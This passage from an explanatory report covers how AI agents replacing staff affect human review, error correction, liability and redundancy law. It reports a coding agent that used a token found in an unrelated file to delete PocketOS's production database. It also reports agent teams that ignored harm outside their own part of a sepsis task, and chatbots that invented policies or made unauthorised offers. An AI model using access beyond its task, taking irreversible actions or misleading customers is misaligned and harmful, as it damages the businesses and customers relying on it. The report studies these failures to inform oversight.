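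Experiments on visual search similarly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). The paper also warns that reviewers who see the same mix of cases tend to make the same mistakes. A second reviewer may therefore catch fewer additional mistakes than expected. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people became more likely to accept a model's false alarms as its overall accuracy rose.

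Paying people to stay alert also gets more expensive as AI makes fewer errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this a contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If a company pays a bonus for each error caught and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, a reviewer must check ten times as many cases to earn the same bonus.

A more accurate agent can still be the better choice, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If errors in the worked example fell from 100 a day to ten, and the catch rate under full review fell from 75% to 40%, six errors a day would remain instead of 25. But the 36 reviewers would together catch only four errors a day, and most companies would sensibly move nearly all of those reviewers to other work.

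The savings may not last if the company then gives the agent more to do. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), better screening halves the error rate in reviewing applications, but AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. Applied to the worked example, the same changes would mean 15,000 actions and 150 errors a day, and reviewing 20% of the actions would take 21 people instead of seven.

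Reviewers can also lose the knowledge that makes their checks useful. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* bases this claim largely on research on autopilots, so it is weaker evidence about office work. The loss is more certain when the people who knew the exceptions have left. A reviewer who doesn't know that a customer pays late every August will approve the agent's final demand for payment, however alert they are.

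Companies can reduce most of these problems. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, catch rates rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice may explain part of the rise, but regular feedback is inexpensive. Companies could also plant known errors among the cases, which would make errors less rare and let them measure how many the reviewers catch. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests occasionally taking AI tools away so that people keep their skills.

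### Small teams and missing beginners

The staff who remain after a cut have to do this reviewing on top of their own work. Some duties, such as being on call to deal with failures at any hour, don't shrink with the team. Gergely Orosz, in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, says a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. With one-week turns, each engineer is on call for about nine weeks a year in a team of six, 13 in a team of four and 17 in a team of three.

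Meta's planned teams of three to five people would all have fallen short of six and had little cover for absences. If one person in a team of five is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment, two people are left to do all the work, including approving what the agents produce that day.

Neighbouring teams can share an on-call rota, but then the engineer who gets the call at night may not know the system that has failed. Pan and colleagues studied an agent that helps engineers sort through incidents, and a good one might spare people many unnecessary calls. Someone still has to decide, even at night, whether to let the agent change a live system.

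Cutting junior posts saves money now but leaves fewer experienced people to review agents' work later. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense because reviewers need to know the work to see that a plausible answer is wrong.

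Most people get that knowledge by doing the work, starting with the simple tasks that companies now give to agents. IBM cited a future shortage of experienced staff as a reason for hiring more beginners. Beginners might also learn by reviewing agents' work, but probably only if someone experienced checks their reviews, and Orosz points out that small teams offer less mentoring.

### Agents that check other agents

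*Aligning AI Teams*, a November study by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), found that adding agents can make the work less safe and that having them review one another doesn't reliably fix this. A company short of reviewers may still want to use agents for the job, since they are cheap and don't get tired.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model.

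With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model, or one that did well on a different task, will work safely in a team.

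Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix the problems they found. Each agent kept to its own part and ignored harm elsewhere, explained it away or left it to other agents. On the sepsis task, 84% of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker on the news task.

The researchers tried having agents review each other's code, having the manager review it, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems, but none of these reliably closed the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any part of it, helped more. Adding a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve to this arrangement was the most reliable remedy.

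Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and they designed the programming tasks so that safety and cost had to conflict. Their results don't show that agents are poor at finding ordinary mistakes, such as a refund for the wrong amount. In Yan's experiment, the model that screened actions sent a person all seven that needed human review, although seven actions is a very small test.

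A checking agent adds less if it misses the same errors as the other checks. Suppose an agent catches 75 of 100 errors, and a person then reviews everything and catches 75% of the rest, leaving about six. If the person instead misses exactly the errors the agent missed, 25 remain and the second check catches nothing new. Using a different model for the check makes this overlap less likely.

In the worked example, an agent could read all 5,000 actions and pass the 1,000 most doubtful to the seven reviewers. Someone would still have to check some of the 4,000 it let through. If each day's 4,000 contain 20 errors, checking a random 100 a day would take five hours a day and find about ten errors over 20 working days. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the checking agent lets an error through, provided the person checking knows the work well enough to recognize one.

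## Who corrects and pays for an agent's mistakes?

The company that runs an agent usually has to correct its mistakes. Courts in Canada and Germany have also held companies responsible when their own chatbots misled customers. But if nobody notices a mistake, the customer bears the loss. Staff cuts make this more likely, because people still do most of the work of finding an error, tracing who it affected and putting it right.

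### From the first complaint to the last refund

Suppose the shop in the £140 boots example forgot to give its agent the holiday extension. By 9 January, the agent has wrongly refused 400 refunds.

Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. When a customer complains about a refusal, an employee has to realise that the agent is refusing everyone in the same position. An experienced support worker might see this at the second complaint, but if complaints go back to the agent, it may refuse again.

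The shop then has to stop the agent, which is easy only if someone else can do the work. If 300 refund requests arrive each day and each takes six minutes, handling them takes 30 hours, or just over four people working seven hours each. A shop that has kept only two people can handle 140 requests a day, so its backlog will grow by 160 a day, and its managers may be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

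Paying the 400 refunds is simple once the shop knows whom to pay. A search of the agent's records will find customers who asked for a refund, but it may miss those who only asked whether they could return something and then gave up. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether agents are ready for use, argues that a company should be able to reconstruct who acted, with what authority, on what evidence and under which policy. Without such records, the shop would have to write to everyone who bought something in December.

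Some cases will need judgment. For example, a customer may have given the boots away after the refusal, and somebody with authority has to decide what the shop owes them. Finally, the shop has to correct the policy text and rerun the refused cases through the agent to check that it now gets them right.

A wrong reply is often easy to correct if the company finds it quickly. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. The policy did not exist, and a co-founder corrected the bot's reply on Reddit, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

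An agent's wrong answer can do permanent damage if the customer acts on it. If an insurer's AI agent gives the wrong deadline for a claim, a correction after the real deadline helps only if the insurer agrees to waive it. A leaked medical record is worse, because the company can warn the patient but can't undo the disclosure. Deleted data may be recoverable if there is a copy the agent couldn't reach.

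### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, does not mention job cuts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and there is no sign that they played any part.

The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, where engineers try out changes, it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent used a token (a code that works like a password) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the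 account.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weaker evidence than the record of the command.

Recovery took days. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. The newest backup PocketOS could access was three months old. Restoring it let the rental businesses use the software again, but without any bookings made since. On Saturday morning, the businesses had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were still being charged but no longer had an account.

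Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site disaster backups and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS presumably then had to merge the recovered data with everything its clients had entered over the weekend.

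Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands. Crane also complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the option wasn't obvious to someone creating a token. PocketOS contributed too, by keeping the token where the agent could read it and having no recent backup elsewhere. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery out of reach of whatever might cause the failure.

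A 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS, because Crane noticed almost immediately. It would be less help to a company that had cut the people who watch its systems at weekends, especially if the agent deleted something nobody used until Monday.

PocketOS and its clients had to do much of the emergency work, and Railway's engineers handled the recovery. Crane consulted lawyers, but there is no mention of compensation in the published accounts. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

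### Air Canada's C$812.02

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim the bereavement fare after booking. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at that fare. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

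Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

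The error was plain, but the correction was slow. Moffatt applied for the refund in November 2022, and an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The ruling came a year later. The airline said it had noted the problem in order to update the chatbot, but the decision gives no sign that the airline looked for other customers given the same answer.

The small-claims tribunal's decision in the Air Canada case doesn't bind other courts, so PYMNTS overstates its effect when it writes that the case "established" companies' liability for what their AI systems tell customers. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a clearly written term could have protected the airline.

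Two later German rulings reached similar conclusions. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for false claims by its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In June 2026, another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued, among other defences, that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026).

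A Chinese court took a different view in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised to pay the user, named Liang, if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI can't make a legally binding promise on its own and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one, according to Sixth Tone. The law firm Gowling WLG says that neither side appealed and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

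Much of the difference is that Liang asked a general chatbot about a university its provider didn't run, while Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares. A company that puts an agent in charge of its refunds would find it much harder to argue that it never authorised the agent to discuss them.

### When the bot makes a deal

An agent can also agree to something its employer didn't want. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, what the company has permitted, from apparent authority, what the company's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe it has permitted. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to customer service bots and argues that customers have good reason to trust a bot that carries a company's branding and has an official customer service role. On that view, a dealer might still be bound by its bot's offer of $27,000 even if it had secretly instructed the bot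 never to offer more than $20,000.

The Autopian reports that BMW Toronto's online AI representative, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 for a car and said that a counteroffer of $28,000 "sounds reasonable". A salesperson soon called to withdraw the offer, but the dealership later honoured it. No court was involved, so the dealership was at most embarrassed into paying, despite the headline of Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a similar dispute, in which a warranty company's chatbot agreed to pay a customer $3,000 for a replacement unit and the customer argued that the company had to honour the agreement.

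Customers can't expect to win every such case. If a bot offers a new car for a dollar, a court would probably find that no reasonable buyer could have believed the offer was serious.

There is less law on agents that act on a user's behalf. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI browser off Amazon's website. It held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site under a federal computer-crime law, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The ruling does not make users responsible for everything their agents do. The case was about access to a website, not a purchase that went wrong, and the court said it was setting no broader principle about agents or liability, as Retail Insight Network reported.

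### What the vendor's contract leaves out

A company that has compensated its customers may want the agent's vendor to pay it back, but whether the vendor has to depends mostly on their contract. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance-industry report that found standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. This is a second-hand summary, so the usual cap may vary more than it suggests.

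With such a cap, a shop that pays its vendor $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000. If the agent wrongly refunded $400,000 before anyone noticed, the shop would lose at least $340,000. It might recover nothing if the contract makes the shop responsible for checking the agent's work or if the shop supplied the wrong returns policy.

Insurance can cover part of the cost of an agent's mistakes. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, launched policies through the start-up Armilla that cover court claims by customers or others harmed by a faulty AI product, according to PYMNTS. As described, the policies would have helped the airline that Moffatt sued, but not a shop that had lost money by paying out too many refunds.

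How much a company saves by cutting staff depends partly on damages caps and insurance premiums, because a company that dismisses its reviewers still bears most of the risk they were controlling.

### What employers must do before cutting jobs

Redundancy law mostly regulates how employers cut jobs and rarely requires them to show that the software can do the work. In Great Britain, an employer planning at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must consult staff representatives, including on ways to avoid the cuts. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if there are 100 or more. Since April 2026, tribunals have been able to award each affected worker up to 180 days' pay if the employer fails to consult. US federal law generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs but doesn't require them to consult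 or justify the decision. New York's notice also includes a question about automation. Where employers have to consult, staff can expose a bad forecast, as they did at Commonwealth Bank.

Chinese rulings have gone further and addressed whether adopting AI justifies dismissal. Beijing's labour authorities published a case in December 2025 in which a company had dismissed a map-data collector after switching to AI. In 2026, Hangzhou's Intermediate People's Court ruled on the dismissal of a quality-assurance supervisor who had refused a new post with a 40% pay cut. The employers lost both cases. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances, but adopting AI didn't qualify because it was the companies' own choice. The rulings don't ban automation, and an employer can still offer retraining, a reasonable transfer or an agreed departure.

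The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself, but only for certain uses. High-risk uses include choosing whom to hire or dismiss and assessing whether a person is creditworthy. An agent that handles retail refunds would not normally count as high-risk. A company using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The company must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them.

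These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other uses on the Act's list. So a European company that cut staff in 2026 could not use the Act to decide how many reviewers to keep. The Act still won't specify a number when the duties take effect in 2027.

### The allegation against Meta

The Meta employees' lawsuit concerns a different kind of mistake, one that affects staff. Twenty-six employees allege that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to lay off and that these systems penalised people for taking medical or family leave. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports that, according to the employees, the measures included keystroke monitoring and dashboards of AI use, both of which would show no activity for someone on maternity leave. The complaint, quoted in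 the Los Angeles Times' *Meta accused of using AI to pick employees with medical conditions* (2026), says some senior leaders had trained a personal AI agent, called a "second brain", so that Meta could keep using their output during leave.

Meta denies this. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Linh Doan, one of Meta's HR directors, stated that business leaders made the choices using criteria such as job level, past performance ratings and skills, and that AI made none of them. In its declarations, Meta denies using AI in the terminations in any way. The Next Web reports that the company says people also decide performance ratings, which matters because a manager could make every decision and still rely on a rating that software had lowered.

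In July, Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs, though he found that the case raised "serious questions". He wrote that the employees lacked the evidence to disprove Meta's account because they "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Courthouse News' *No immediate relief for Meta workers claiming AI fired them*. He reasoned that an arbitrator could later compensate them for lost pay, health cover and shares. He was more concerned about four employees on work visas, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country, a harm that back pay wouldn't undo.

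At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the record didn't persuade him that the employees were likely to win, and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration. He had not decided whether the allegation was true. In arbitration, the employees could ask for an independent audit of how Meta chose whom to lay off (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Arbitration is usually private, so outsiders may never see the results of an audit.

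### The right to reach a person

Customers have a right to human help only in some cases. EU data protection law generally lets people ask for a person to review a decision that software made alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. That would cover a refused loan but probably not a refused £140 refund. EU rules that apply from 19 June 2026 also let consumers ask for a person when a company uses tools such as chatbots to sell them financial services online.

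A broader law in Spain, the customer service act of December 2025, requires large companies to let customers speak to a person by the end of December 2026. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States.

A right to be transferred to a person is useful only if somebody answers and can change the outcome. Spain's act also sets targets for how quickly companies answer calls, and a company that has cut its support team too far may miss those targets.

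### Who has to be told?

Companies generally don't have to tell the public about mistakes an agent makes in ordinary business. Their duties depend on the kind of harm and who suffered it, and usually not on whether an agent or a person caused it.

| Failure | Whom the company may have to tell |
|---|---|
| An agent leaks or destroys personal data in the EU | The data protection regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the people affected if the risk is high |
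| A listed US company has a material cybersecurity incident | Investors, within four business days of deciding that it is material |
| A high-risk system causes a serious incident in the EU | The system's provider and the authorities, once those duties apply |
| An agent wrongly refuses thousands of small refunds | Usually nobody, though the company still owes the money |

The last row probably covers most of customer service agents' mistakes. The PocketOS deletion might also have stayed private. US state data breach laws mostly concern people who obtain personal data without permission, and the agent deleted the data without leaking it. PocketOS had to explain the missing bookings to its clients, but the public knows about the case because Crane chose to publish it.

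FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has warned them to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond what the user intended, according to PYMNTS. Such procedures should improve firms' internal controls, but they don't give customers a list of failures.

Public databases fill some of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes PocketOS. The AI-generated summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of all backups. But Railway later recovered the data, and the 30 hours may be Crane's count of how long PocketOS had waited for an answer about recovery. By then, its clients were already working from the old backup. A report from one of the companies could have corrected both details, but no rule required PocketOS, Cursor or Railway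 to file one with the monitor.
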